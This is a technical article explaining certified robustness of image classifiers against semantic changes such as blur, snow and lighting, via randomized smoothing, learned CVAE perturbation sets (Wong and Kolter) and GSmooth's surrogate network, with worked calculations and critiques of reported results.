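# Certified robustness to image changes that have no formula: randomized smoothing with learned transformation models

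## Certificates for image changes that have no formula

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that assigns a label to a picture. A little blur, a change of lighting or a few carefully chosen pixel values can turn a correct label into a wrong one, even on pictures that people find easy. Certified robustness is the area of machine learning research that proves limits on such failures. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated range will alter the label a particular classifier gives a particular picture.

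Researchers first developed certificates for changes with a simple mathematical description, mainly small additions to the pixel values. Many changes that matter outside the laboratory, such as snow, fog or a new facial expression, can't be written as a short equation. These are *semantic transformations*, which alter the picture but not its correct label. Since about 2020, several groups have trained a network to imitate such a change and then certified a classifier against the imitation. How useful such a certificate is depends on both the proof and the quality of the imitation.

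### A road sign in snow

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, illustrate the problem with one street sign under varying amounts of snow. Every picture shows the same sign, so a classifier should give them all the same label. The usual check is to collect snowy pictures and count the errors. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports such a count for a recent driving system, which missed 0.27% of signs in heavy snow and 0.52% in clear weather. Both rates are very low, but they are averages over the pictures in one dataset, and the lower rate in heavy snow suggests that the choice of pictures matters as well as the weather. Neither rate rules out that the system fails on a particular sign at a particular density of snow.

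A deliberate search for failures usually finds more of them than an average suggests. In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) altered the contrast and brightness of pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, by up to 40%. An ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 88.6% on the unaltered pictures to 21.0% when an attacker tried settings at random, and to 9.6% under more methodical attacks. A failed attack proves little, because a better one may succeed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had held up in their inventors' tests.

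A certificate covers every setting in its range, including those that nobody tried. In the snow example from *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022), a model certified on a picture up to severity 0.5 may still mislabel that picture at severity 1.0, even if it labels other pictures at 1.0 correctly.

The guarantee only bounds the distance to the nearest picture with a different label, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*. It doesn't establish that the present label is right, or that nobody has already tampered with the picture. A classifier that gives every picture the same label with a confidence of 0.75 earns a certificate for every picture but is useless. Researchers therefore usually report *certified accuracy*, the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly and with a certificate of at least a stated size.

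### Randomized smoothing

Most certificates for learned transformations build on randomized smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues put into its standard form. Because the method needs only the classifier's predictions, it applies to very large networks. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still describes it as the state of the art in robustness certification, and *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) extends it to inputs that combine text with an image.

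The method starts from a *base classifier* f and a picture x. One adds independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value and records the label that f gives to the result. After many repetitions, the label that came up most often is the answer of the *smoothed classifier*. In symbols, the smoothed classifier returns the class c with the largest value of

P( f(x + η) = c ), where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

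An ordinary network does badly on noisy pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on noisy copies too.

Suppose that f answers "stop sign" with probability at least p_A, and that p_A is above one half. Now somebody alters the picture by adding δ to it. The noisy copies of x + δ form a cloud of the same shape as before, with its centre displaced by the length of δ, written ‖δ‖ (the square root of the summed squared changes). The two clouds overlap, so the answers of f on the first limit what its answers on the second can be. To find that limit, Cohen and colleagues ask which base classifier, out of all those consistent with p_A, would do worst after the displacement. An argument close to the Neyman–Pearson lemma of statistics gives the answer. It is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and with all its wrong answers on the side towards which the picture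 has moved. For this worst case the probability of "stop sign" falls to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The value stays above one half, and "stop sign" therefore keeps its majority, for every δ shorter than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

This R is the *certified radius*. The formula combines all the other labels into one. Given a separate upper bound p_B on the probability of the runner-up, the radius becomes R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), which reduces to the shorter formula when p_B = 1 − p_A. This is the largest radius that these probabilities alone can guarantee, because for any change longer than R, some base classifier with the same probabilities would lead to a different label.

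For example, with σ = 0.5 and p_A ≥ 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. After a change of length 0.5, "stop sign" still has a probability of at least 0.91. This lower bound falls to 0.63 at length 1.0 and to one half at 1.16. If f gave the right answer on only 90% of the noisy copies, the radius would be 0.64.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it. Cohen and colleagues draw 100 noisy copies to pick the candidate label, then 100,000 new ones to count how often the network assigns that label. A standard confidence bound for proportions turns the count into a lower bound on p_A, and the procedure abstains if the bound is not above one half. A bound of 0.99 requires about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies to receive the candidate label.

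The bound comes with a confidence level α, which Cohen and colleagues set at 0.001. This means that the random draws of noise will cause the procedure to return too large a radius in at most one run in a thousand. If the bound on p_A is correct, the certificate holds everywhere inside the radius, so α is not the chance of an error somewhere within it. The risk accumulates over many pictures, and among 500 certificates at α = 0.001, the expected number of wrong ones is at most 0.5.

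Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 answers agree, they establish only that p_A ≥ 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, which limits R to roughly 3.8σ. Sampling is slow, too. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one picture from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. According to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, certification still typically takes tens or hundreds of thousands of samples.

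### From pixel noise to parameter noise

A radius of 1.16 in pixel space is tiny compared with the changes weather makes to an image. A change of length 1.0 can alter a thousand pixels by 8 steps each on the usual scale of 0 to 255. If snow shifted every colour value in a 224-by-224 picture by a tenth of the full range, the change would have a length of about 39. Pixel noise cannot produce certificates of that size. In the ImageNet experiments of Cohen and colleagues, certified accuracy was 49% at radius 0.5 and only 12% at radius 3.

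The same snowfall may be a small change by another measure, such as a single number for its severity. The *true transformation* τ turns a picture x into τ(ξ, x), where the *transformation parameter* ξ is the number or vector that sets the strength of the change. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, moved the noise from the pixels to this parameter. Their smoothed classifier returns the label that f gives most often to τ(θ, x) when θ is drawn at random from N(0, σ²I).

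For some transformations, the old formula for R still applies, except that R is now an amount of transformation. For example, suppose the noise shifts the image sideways and vertically with σ = 10 pixels. If f gives the right answer on at least 99% of the randomly shifted copies, the certificate covers every shift of up to 23 pixels, however much the pixel values change.

### Where the proof needs composition

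The main difficulty lies in the qualification "for some transformations". If someone has already altered the picture x, the smoothed classifier receives τ(ξ, x), applies its own random θ, and takes a majority vote over pictures of the form τ(θ, τ(ξ, x)). For shifts this is harmless, because moving a picture by ξ and then by θ is the same as moving it once by ξ + θ. The vote is therefore over shifted copies of x, with the noise centred on ξ instead of zero. This is the displaced cloud of the original proof, so the rest of the argument still holds.

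A transformation is *resolvable* if applying it twice always equals applying it once with some combined parameter:

τ(θ, τ(ξ, x)) = τ(γ(θ, ξ), x).

Here γ is a rule for combining the two parameters that works for every picture. Li and colleagues also require it to be smooth and one-to-one in θ. Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a bell-shaped weighted average of its surroundings, satisfies the definition because the squared widths of the bells add up. A blur of radius 3 followed by one of radius 4 is exactly a blur of radius 5, since 9 + 16 = 25. Brightness and contrast changes combine less simply. Adding b₁ to every pixel and multiplying by e^(k₁), then doing the same with b₂ and k₂, is equivalent to a single step with contrast k₁ + k₂ and brightness b₁ + e^(−k₁)b₂. This transformation is still resolvable, but deriving a certified radius for it takes extra work.

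Pixelation, which replaces each block of pixels with its average, does not compose, meaning that two pixelations in a row may not equal any single pixelation. For example, averaging a row of six pixels with the values 0, 0, 0, 12, 0, 6 in blocks of two gives 0, 0, 6, 6, 3, 3, and averaging that in blocks of three gives 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4. Averaging the original row in blocks of three gives 0, 0, 0, 6, 6, 6, and no other block size gives the two-step result either. Zoom blur, which averages a picture with enlarged copies of itself, also does not compose, because a second application mixes in enlargements of enlargements. Hao and colleagues class both as non-resolvable.

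Without composition, the standard proof fails at its first step. The probability p_A describes how f behaves on pictures of the form τ(θ, x). After the change, the smoothed classifier takes its majority over pictures that no single application of τ to x could produce. The proof can then no longer compare two overlapping distributions in the same space, and p_A puts no limit on what f does with the new pictures.

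Averaging over transformed pictures may still help in practice, and Fischer and colleagues call it a heuristic defence in such cases. For example, *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) smooths a classifier of radar images over computer-generated views of the target, which improved accuracy under every attack tested. Such results are empirical evidence, like failed attacks and test averages, because a majority vote over generated pictures does not by itself yield a certified radius.

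Rotation is a borderline case. Angles add, but the rotated picture has to fit back onto the pixel grid, and because of the rounding, two turns of 15° do not give quite the same picture as one turn of 30°. As Fischer and colleagues explain, it therefore matters whether one certifies the original or the altered picture. With pixel noise it doesn't matter, because if the radius around the altered picture is larger than the alteration, the original lies inside it and must have the same label. With rotation, turning the altered picture back does not recover the original, so a certificate computed at the altered picture doesn't cover the original. One must either have the clean picture or, as Fischer and colleagues do for rotation, calculate every original that could have led to the altered one. That calculation needs the formula, so changes without a formula require the clean picture. This *clean-input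 requirement* is a problem for a car in a snowstorm, whose camera has only the snowy picture.

Li and colleagues took the hand-made approach furthest with TSS, a system that uses noise suited to each transformation. For blur, whose parameter can't be negative, exponential noise gives larger radii than Gaussian noise. For rotation and scaling, they check many closely spaced settings, prove a bound on how far the picture can change between neighbouring settings, and cover the gaps with ordinary pixel noise. On ImageNet they certified 51.6% of pictures against blur up to radius 6 and 30.4% against rotation up to 30° either way. But they had to derive the rotation bound from the geometry of rotation, and snow has no comparable geometry from which to derive one. On the hardest setting of a benchmark of common corruptions, including snow, fog and frost, they could only measure accuracy, which was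 21.9% on ImageNet against 18.3% for an ordinary network. Later work has made the bounds tighter and more general without removing this restriction. In *General Lipschitz*, Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2023) compute certificates numerically for any combination of resolvable transformations, and they report 49% certified accuracy for shifts on ImageNet, against 28% for TSS. Their method still needs a rule for combining parameters.

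### Three sets of images

A *learned transformation*, τ̂, is a network that imitates τ. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, train one on pairs of pictures that show a scene before and after the change. The trained network is itself a formula that can be used in a proof, so nobody has to write one by hand for a change such as snow. Some systems keep an explicit parameter ξ for the strength of the change, and GSmooth makes the composition argument work by adding further noise inside the network. Others use a *generator* g, which turns a picture x and a latent code z, a short vector of numbers, into an altered picture g(z, x). If x stays fixed and the noise is added to z, composition is not a problem, because codes add like any other vectors. However, this approach requires x to be the clean picture.

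Either way, there are now several sets of pictures around a clean picture x of the road sign, and it's easy to slide from one to another:

- The *real set* holds every picture that τ can make from x, which here means every snowfall that might come between the camera and the sign.
- The *imitated set* holds every picture that τ̂ can make from x within the permitted range of its parameter or code.
- The *covered set* holds the pictures for which the theorem fixes the label, typically τ̂(ξ, x) for every ξ shorter than R.

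The proof covers only τ̂, so the certificate gives no protection, however large R is, against a real picture that τ̂ cannot produce or come close to. If all the training pairs showed light, dry flakes, wet snow stuck to the face of the sign may well fall outside the imitated set. A blizzard might fall inside the set but beyond R. It is less dangerous for τ̂ to also make pictures that no weather would produce. The classifier then has to handle those pictures too, which will probably mean a smaller radius or no certificate.

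The real set and the imitated set will hardly ever share a picture, because two images made of many thousands of numbers almost never match exactly. Overlap therefore has to mean that the sets contain pictures close to each other. Wong and Kolter make this precise with the necessary subset property, which requires the imitated set to contain a picture within a stated distance of a given real altered picture. Their companion property, sufficient likelihood, requires the network to produce pictures like the real one with reasonable probability. The distance between what τ and τ̂ make from the same picture is the *fidelity error* ε, and a guarantee about real snow has to allow for it.

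The two properties can be checked only on collected pairs, so the certificate, which was supposed to replace testing on samples, still depends on a sampled test of τ̂. Wu and colleagues accept that their guarantee is only as good as this network's imitation of the weather. They see failed proofs as a partial remedy, because each yields a specific image that the classifier gets wrong. A person can inspect the image and judge whether the classifier or τ̂ is at fault. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes making such inspection a regular part of verification. A successful proof yields no such image, so the result doesn't reveal kinds of snow that τ̂ never learned to make.

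## Smoothing over corruptions learned by a conditional autoencoder

Wong and Kolter put the smoothing noise on the latent code of a generator that had learned to corrupt pictures. They trained it on pairs made up of a clean picture x and a corrupted version x̃. For their main experiment they used a public benchmark that applies common corruptions to CIFAR-10, and kept 12 of its 15 types at the highest severity:

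- four blurs: defocus, glass, motion and zoom
- three kinds of weather: snow, frost and fog
- five digital changes: brightness, contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

The other three corruptions were left out because they are forms of pixel noise, which ordinary smoothing already handles. Applying the remaining 12 to 50,000 training pictures gave 600,000 pairs of clean and corrupted pictures. Computer programs generate all 12 corruptions, as Locus Lab (2020), the blog of Kolter's research group, acknowledges, so the "snow" in these results is simulated rather than photographed.

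### Training on pairs

An autoencoder is a pair of networks trained together, an encoder that compresses a picture into a short code and a decoder that rebuilds the picture from the code. In a *variational* autoencoder, the encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution over codes instead of a single code, and the decoder uses a code drawn at random from that distribution. A *conditional* variational autoencoder (CVAE) also gives the networks a second input, here the clean picture. Since the decoder already has the clean picture, the code only has to describe the corruption. Locus Lab credits this for the sharpness of the results, because variational autoencoders that must generate a whole picture from the code tend to produce blurry ones.

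The system has three networks:

- The *encoder* receives both x and x̃ and outputs a Gaussian over codes that describe this particular corruption.
- The *prior network* receives only x and outputs a Gaussian with mean μ(x) and spread s(x), which covers the corruptions that x might plausibly undergo.
- The *decoder* receives x and a code and outputs a picture.

Training balances two penalties. The first is the squared distance between x̃ and the decoder's output image, and the second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's Gaussian is from the prior network's. The second penalty is necessary because the encoder needs x̃ as an input, and x̃ isn't available when generating new corruptions. Codes must then come from the prior network, so training has to keep the useful codes likely under that network's Gaussian.

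After training, the prior network and the decoder together form the generator g. It takes a standardised code z, computes μ(x) + s(x)·z coordinate by coordinate, and passes the result to the decoder. A single ball of codes then serves for every picture, and the learned perturbation set is

S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ρ }.

Wong and Kolter write ε for the radius ρ. Wu and colleagues point out that s(x) differs from picture to picture, so the same radius can allow a wide range of corruption for one picture and a narrow range for another. At the centre of the ball, z = 0, the decoder produces a picture from the prior network's mean. This is not the clean picture x, and the training pairs used for the main results did not train the decoder to return x.

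To choose ρ, Wong and Kolter encoded every pair in a validation set, measured the distance from the mean of each encoder Gaussian to the centre of the ball, and took the largest distance, which was 28 for CIFAR-10. They preferred a set that was too large to one that was too small, because a small set would leave out some of the corruptions that a classifier has to withstand. However, the ball may also contain pictures unlike any corruption in the data.

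### What the two theorems prove

For a pair (x, x̃), the *necessary subset property* means that some code z with ‖z‖ ≤ ρ puts g(z, x) within the fidelity error ε of x̃. This is easy to satisfy on its own, since the set of all possible images, as Locus Lab notes, has the property with no error.

The *sufficient likelihood property* discourages such oversized sets. Each z drawn from a standard Gaussian truncated at radius ρ defines a Gaussian over images centred at g(z, x). The property holds if the probability density at x̃, averaged over z, is at least a stated value.

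Both theorems start from the same assumption about a pair. The decoder's average squared error on x̃, over codes drawn from the encoder, is at most D, and the KL divergence in coordinate i of the code is at most K_i/2. To state Theorem 1, pick a share q between 0 and 1, and let r be the radius of the ball that holds a share q of a standard Gaussian with k coordinates. The theorem then proves that there is a code z with

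‖z‖ ≤ B·r + √(K₁ + … + K_k) and ‖g(z, x) − x̃‖² ≤ D/q,

where B is at least 1 and grows with the largest K_i.

The first step of the proof uses the central ball of the encoder's Gaussian that holds a share q of its probability. If the squared error were above D/q everywhere in this ball, the ball alone would push the average above D, so some code in it must have a squared error of at most D/q. The second step bounds this code's distance from the centre of the prior network's Gaussian. By the triangle inequality, the distance is at most the radius of the encoder's ball, rescaled by B, plus the distance between the two centres. A small KL divergence keeps both terms small.

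Theorem 2 covers typical codes, drawn at random from the prior cut off at radius r. Their average squared error is at most H·D/q, where H grows exponentially with r and the K_i. Bounding this error also bounds the likelihood, which gives the second property.

Wong and Kolter don't put their experimental values into these formulas. Doing so for CIFAR-10, where the average KL divergence was 69.3, gives K_i that add up to at least 139. With k = 512 and q = ½, r is about 22.6. B is lowest when the divergence is spread evenly over all the coordinates. Even then, B would be about 1.39, and Theorem 1 would guarantee a suitable code only within a radius of about 43, which is larger than the 28 used in the experiments. The value of H, as the proof defines it, exceeds 10²⁰⁰, so the bound in Theorem 2 is numerically useless.

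The theorems show that lowering the training loss tightens both bounds, so they are better read as a reason to train a CVAE than as evidence about the one Wong and Kolter trained. In the ideal limit, D and every K_i reach zero. Wong and Kolter warn that this may be unattainable in practice. With 12 corruptions of the same picture, D and every K_i cannot all be zero. If every K_i were zero, the encoder would assign the same codes to fog and snow, and the decoder would have no information about which to draw.

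In the theorem, D and the K_i belong to one pair, and some pairs can have a large loss even when the average loss is small. Later summaries by Wu and colleagues and in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* therefore overstate the result when they describe it as covering any real pair once the loss over the whole population is small.

The evidence that the trained set contains the corruptions therefore comes from measurements on test pictures. The best code found within radius 28 reproduced the corrupted picture with a mean squared error of about 0.005 per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. This error is small for one value but adds up over the 3,072 values in a picture. The error was 0.029 for random codes and 0.17 for codes chosen to make it as large as possible. No theorem limits this maximum error. Wong and Kolter show why with a function that has a tall, narrow spike.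 Its average can shrink towards zero while its maximum grows without limit. They don't consider a large maximum a defect in itself, since a set that contains both fog and blur must contain pictures far from either one.

### The smoothing procedure

With x fixed, f(g(z, x)) is a classifier whose input is the vector z, so Cohen and colleagues' procedure and proof apply unchanged. The noise η, drawn from N(0, σ²I), now goes into the latent code, and f labels the generated pictures g(η, x). Wong and Kolter kept the confidence level α = 0.001 and the 100 samples for choosing a candidate label, but measured the label's share over 10,000 further samples instead of 100,000.

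The radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is now a length in the latent space. The certificate guarantees that the most common label of f(g(z + η, x)) stays the same for every code z shorter than R.

The base classifier must also be trained on noisy codes. In an example from the Locus Lab blog, the generator's perturbation set had a radius of 11, and a search through the latent space quickly found a blurred version of a CIFAR-10 frog that an ordinary classifier, trained without this noise, labelled "cat". Smoothing the same classifier with a noise level of 0.01 gave a certified radius of about 0.0005. The certificate used only 500 samples, but with so little noise, more samples could not have raised the radius to a practical size.

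Wong and Kolter chose their noise levels from the ceiling that the number of samples puts on R. If all 10,000 samples receive the same label, the lower bound on p_A is the value p at which such unanimity would have a probability of 0.001:

p = 0.001^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.99931, and Φ⁻¹(0.99931) ≈ 3.20.

So no certificate can exceed 3.20σ. The target radii were 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, which are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the code lengths of corrupted pictures. Dividing each by 3.20 gives σ = 0.84, 1.22 and 3.19.

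With this choice, each noise level reaches its target radius only if all 10,000 labels agree. At σ = 0.84, a single different label lowers the certified radius from 2.7 to about 2.63.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The three smoothed models gave these results, in per cent of test pictures:

| Noise level σ | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, 12 corruptions | Accuracy, 3 unseen corruptions | Certified at 2.7 | Certified at 3.9 | Certified at 10.2 |
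|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 93.8 | 92.5 | 84.2 | 34.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.22 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.9 | 66.1 | 15.3 | 0 |
| 3.19 | 86.7 | 84.7 | 65.0 | 86.7 | 39.4 | 0 |

The unseen corruptions are Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation. The zeros for the two lower noise levels follow from the ceiling on the certified radius, which is 2.7 at σ = 0.84 and 3.9 at σ = 1.22. The 34.7% and 15.3% are the shares of pictures for which all 10,000 samples received the right label. At σ = 3.19 a radius of 10.2 was possible, but the vote was not unanimous for any picture.

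At σ = 3.19, the table gives 86.7% for both the clean accuracy and the certified accuracy at radius 2.7, and the second figure looks doubtful. Certifying a radius of 2.7 requires about 80% of the samples to agree, and a radius of 3.9 requires about 89%. If the table is right, no correctly classified picture had an agreement below 80%, yet more than half of them fell between 80% and 89%. That would be a strange distribution, so the certified figure may be a copying error. There is no similar reason to doubt the 39.4% at radius 3.9.

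Interpreting a latent radius requires knowing which corruptions it contains. Wong and Kolter found that each corruption has its own range of code lengths. All of the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression lies within radius 5, while snow, frost, fog, elastic distortion and glass blur lie beyond it. A radius of 3.9 includes most of the defocus blur and JPEG compression, so the 39.4% is meaningful for those two corruptions.

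The results are much weaker for weather. The table jumps from 3.9 to 10.2, so it gives no certified accuracy just beyond 5, where weather corruptions begin. Certified accuracy at 10.2 is zero, and a quarter of the corrupted pictures have codes longer than that. These certificates would be of little use for classifying the road sign in the snowstorm, even if the generator imitated snow perfectly.

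Attacks on a differently trained classifier suggest that the proof method is part of the problem. In adversarial training, a classifier learns from the worst pictures that a search can find, here a search through the latent codes. Wong and Kolter trained such a classifier and then attacked it with a stronger search. It still labelled 72.1% of pictures correctly at radius 2.7, 66.1% at 3.9 and 55.6% at 10.2. A classifier with ordinary training scored 20.1%, 17.8% and 10.1% at the same radii. These figures are upper limits, since a better attack could lower them, but undiscovered attacks seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between 55.6% and the proven accuracy of zero at radius 10.2.

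Apart from the certificates, training on generated corruptions improved accuracy on ordinary corrupted pictures. The model with σ = 0.84 classified 92.5% of them correctly, compared with 87.7% for a classifier trained directly on the corrupted pictures in the dataset.

### Noise that overshoots the learned set

Wong and Kolter attribute the zero at radius 10.2 to the length of the random codes, which they put at approximately 23 for σ = 3.19, well beyond the 75th percentile and close to the edge of the set at 28. This figure doesn't fit their latent dimension. A Gaussian vector with k coordinates nearly always has a length close to σ√k. Their encoder outputs codes of 512 numbers, although they list the decoder's input as 500. Since √512 is about 22.6, a length of 23 is what one would expect at σ = 1. At σ = 3.19, the typical length is about 72, or 71 if k is 500. A length of 23 would require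 a latent space of only about 52 dimensions.

The corrected number strengthens their explanation. The noise lies at about 2.6 times the set's radius, and individual draws differ in length by only 2 or 3, so practically none of them falls inside. The typical length is 19 at σ = 0.84, well within the radius of 28, and about 28 at σ = 1.22, which is at the edge.

The certificate is still valid at σ = 3.19, because the proof holds for any function g, whatever its pictures look like. But the base classifier now votes on pictures made from codes whose norm is about three times that of typical draws from the prior. This probably explains both the lower clean accuracy and the lack of unanimous votes.

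Drawing more samples would help only a little. Certifying the full radius of 28 with 10,000 samples would require a σ of 8.75, and the typical noise vector would then have a length of 198. With 100,000 samples, the largest certifiable radius rises to about 3.8σ, so certifying 28 would still require a typical length of about 167. In general, the typical noise vector is √k/3.2 times as long as the largest radius that 10,000 samples can certify. This ratio is about 7 for k = 512 and falls to 1 only when the code has about ten coordinates. Smoothing therefore works better with a very small latent space, but a generator that has to imitate 12 corruptions may need a larger one.

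### Changes of lighting

The second experiment used photographs of real lighting changes. The Multi-Illumination dataset contains about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 different lightings. The task was to label every pixel with its material, such as wood, metal or fabric, so each certificate applies to a single pixel. Because the dataset has no clean version of a scene, Wong and Kolter trained the CVAE on random pairs of lightings, with one photograph as the input and the other as the target. The code had 256 numbers, and the learned set had a radius of 17.

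With σ = 6.90, the smoothed model labelled 30.7% of pixels correctly under ordinary lighting changes. At radius 7.35, 12.4% of pixels had labels that were both correct and certified, which is fewer than half of the pixels the model labelled correctly. That radius is the median code length, so it covers about half of the lighting changes, those with the shortest codes. An adversarially trained model labelled 41.7% of pixels correctly under ordinary lighting changes and 39.4% under a search-based attack at radius 7.35. The smoothed model's accuracy under ordinary changes was therefore about a quarter lower than the adversarially trained model's.

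The noise again reached far beyond the learned set, with a typical length of 6.90 × √256, or about 110, against a radius of 17. Wong and Kolter chose σ = 6.90 so that the largest possible certified radius would be 17, or 2.46σ. At α = 0.001, that is the maximum for 1,000 unanimous samples, not 10,000, which indicates that each certificate rested on 1,000 samples. If α applied to each pixel separately, a picture of 125 by 187 pixels could contain up to 23 wrong certificates on average.

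### The classifier needs the clean picture

In the procedure above, the generator receives the clean picture every time. The example code from Locus Lab also passes the unaltered frog to the generator, together with the noise. A deployed classifier receives only the corrupted picture. Wong and Kolter don't discuss this difference. The argument below is an inference from their algorithm and the composition theorem of Fischer and colleagues.

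Write F(z, x) for the most common label of f(g(z + η, x)) when η is random noise. The certificate guarantees that

F(z, x) = F(0, x) for every z shorter than R.

Now suppose that a corruption with code z has already happened, and that the generator imitates it perfectly. The classifier receives x′ = g(z, x) and knows neither x nor z. If it runs the usual procedure on x′, it returns F(0, x′), which is the most common label of

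f( g(η, g(z, x)) ).

The composition problem arises again here, because the certificate covers a vote over pictures corrupted once, with the code z + η, but the vote in use is over pictures corrupted twice, first with z and then with η. If the input is a blurred frog, the certificate covers a vote over many differently corrupted versions of the sharp frog, but the classifier would be voting over versions of the blurred frog with further corruptions added.

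The two votes agree if the learned transformation composes, in the sense that

g(η, g(z, x)) = g(η + z, x) for every η.

In that case F(0, x′) = F(z, x) = F(0, x), and the guarantee extends to the picture the classifier receives. Hao and colleagues call such a transformation additive, and sideways shifts are an example.

A generator trained on these corruptions can't be expected to compose. Setting η = −z in the condition gives g(−z, g(z, x)) = g(0, x), so the second application would have to undo the first. Pixelation can't be undone because it turns many different pictures into the same one. For example, averaging in blocks of two turns a row of pixels with the values 0 and 12 into 6 and 6, and leaves a row of 6 and 6 unchanged. The training loss doesn't reward composition either, and the generator behind the CIFAR-10 results was given only clean pictures as inputs.

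A different choice of training pairs doesn't solve the problem. Wong and Kolter also trained a generator to turn one corrupted version of a picture into another. After a search for the best code, its error was almost as low, at 0.007 compared with 0.006. This generator was at least trained on corrupted inputs, but a certificate computed from a snowy picture would still apply to votes over pictures generated from that snowy picture, and smoothing the clean picture would produce a different vote. The two votes are connected only if the generator composes. The same applies to the lighting experiment, with the generator's input photograph in place of the clean picture.

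The clean-input requirement is stricter here than it is for rotation. In the rotation certificates of Fischer and colleagues, calculating the certificate may require the clean picture, but the certificate covers the classifier's answer on the rotated picture. With the CVAE, the classifier needs the clean picture as an input every time it runs, and a system that had the clean picture could classify that and ignore the corrupted one. Wu and colleagues replace the vote with a deterministic proof about the same kind of set. They avoid this problem because their result concerns the label that the network itself gives to g(z, x).

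A weaker guarantee holds without the clean picture. The smoothing proof also limits how often the base classifier f is wrong on pictures that have been corrupted once. If the corruption's latent code follows N(z, σ²I), the bound for shifted Gaussian noise applies, with ‖z‖ as the size of the shift. With p_A = 0.99 and ‖z‖ = σ, f gives the right label at least 91% of the time. In use, f needs no smoothing and receives only the corrupted picture. But the guarantee is an average over random corruptions of one scene, so it doesn't rule out an error on any particular picture. It also assumes that the latent codes of real corruptions are distributed like the noise, which Wong and Kolter did not test.

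## GSmooth: a surrogate network with noise added inside it

The autoencoder's certificate doesn't apply to a picture that is already corrupted, because corrupting a picture twice isn't the same as corrupting it once. GSmooth, which Hao and colleagues presented in 2022, addresses this problem with a *surrogate network*, an image-to-image network that imitates one transformation at any chosen strength. GSmooth adds Gaussian noise to both the strength of the transformation and a hidden layer inside the surrogate. The noise in the hidden layer makes up for the lack of a rule for combining two corruptions into one, but it also makes the certified radius smaller.

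### The surrogate network

The surrogate has three parts:

τ̂(ξ, x) = H( F₁(ξ) + F₂(x) ).

F₂ turns the picture x into a list of hidden features, and F₁ turns the strength ξ into a list of the same length. H turns the sum of the two lists into the altered picture. Each list has as many entries as the picture has colour values, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. F₁ and F₂ have only a few simple layers. H does most of the processing and is a U-Net, which shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it again, with shortcuts between matching stages.

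The proof depends on the surrogate network combining the transformation's strength and the image only by addition, in the middle of the network. Noise added to that sum can therefore substitute for a change in either one.

For training, a program corrupts pictures at random strengths, and the surrogate learns to reproduce each corrupted picture from the clean picture and the strength. The training loss is the average absolute difference between the surrogate's output and the program's, which Hao and colleagues found more accurate than other losses. This training requires examples of the transformation at known strengths, which a program could supply for every transformation in the experiments. Defocus blur and pixelation, for example, are easy to compute, but there is no rule for combining two applications of them. In these experiments, the surrogate therefore gives a known transformation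 a structure that the proof can use, rather than discovering an unknown one.

The base classifier f, a 110-layer network, is trained after the surrogate, on pictures with both kinds of noise. Only the surrogate can apply the hidden noise, so f has to learn from the surrogate's output as well as from ordinary pictures.

### Why noise in the hidden layer helps

When the smoothed classifier receives a picture x′, it averages the scores that f gives to many pictures of the form

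H( F₁(θ) + η + F₂(x′) ), where θ ~ N(0, σ₁²I) and η ~ N(0, σ₂²I).

Here θ is a random strength, like the parameter noise of Fischer and colleagues. The *augmented noise* η adds an independent random number to each hidden feature. The smoothed classifier returns the label with the highest average score. As before, p_A is a lower bound on that label's average score, and p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's.

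Let x′ = τ̂(ξ, x) be the image x blurred with strength ξ. Increasing the strength slightly to ξ + dξ changes the classifier's input and therefore the hidden features F₂(x′). To first order, the features change by J·dξ, where J = ∂F₂(τ̂(ξ, x))/∂ξ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the hidden features with respect to the strength.

A shift in the parameter noise reproduces part of this movement. Hao and colleagues use a linear function, F₁(θ) = A₁θ + b₁, after finding that it made the surrogate no less precise. Increasing θ by dξ then moves the hidden features by A₁·dξ. A shift in the augmented noise η can reproduce the remaining (J − A₁)·dξ exactly, because η has a component for every hidden feature and can move in any direction.

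The stronger blur therefore has the same effect on the average as moving both noise clouds slightly off centre. This is the situation in the proof of Cohen and colleagues, where the only thing that matters is the size of the displacement in standard deviations. The parameter noise moves by ‖dξ‖/σ₁ standard deviations and the augmented noise by at most ‖J − A₁‖·‖dξ‖/σ₂. The two noises are independent, so the displacements combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle. Per unit of ξ, the total is at most

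M* = max over ξ of √( 1/σ₁² + ‖∂F₂(τ̂(ξ, x))/∂ξ − A₁‖²/σ₂² ).

The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The norm in this formula, the *Jacobian mismatch*, measures how far the transformation is from one where applying it at two strengths in turn is the same as applying it once at their sum.

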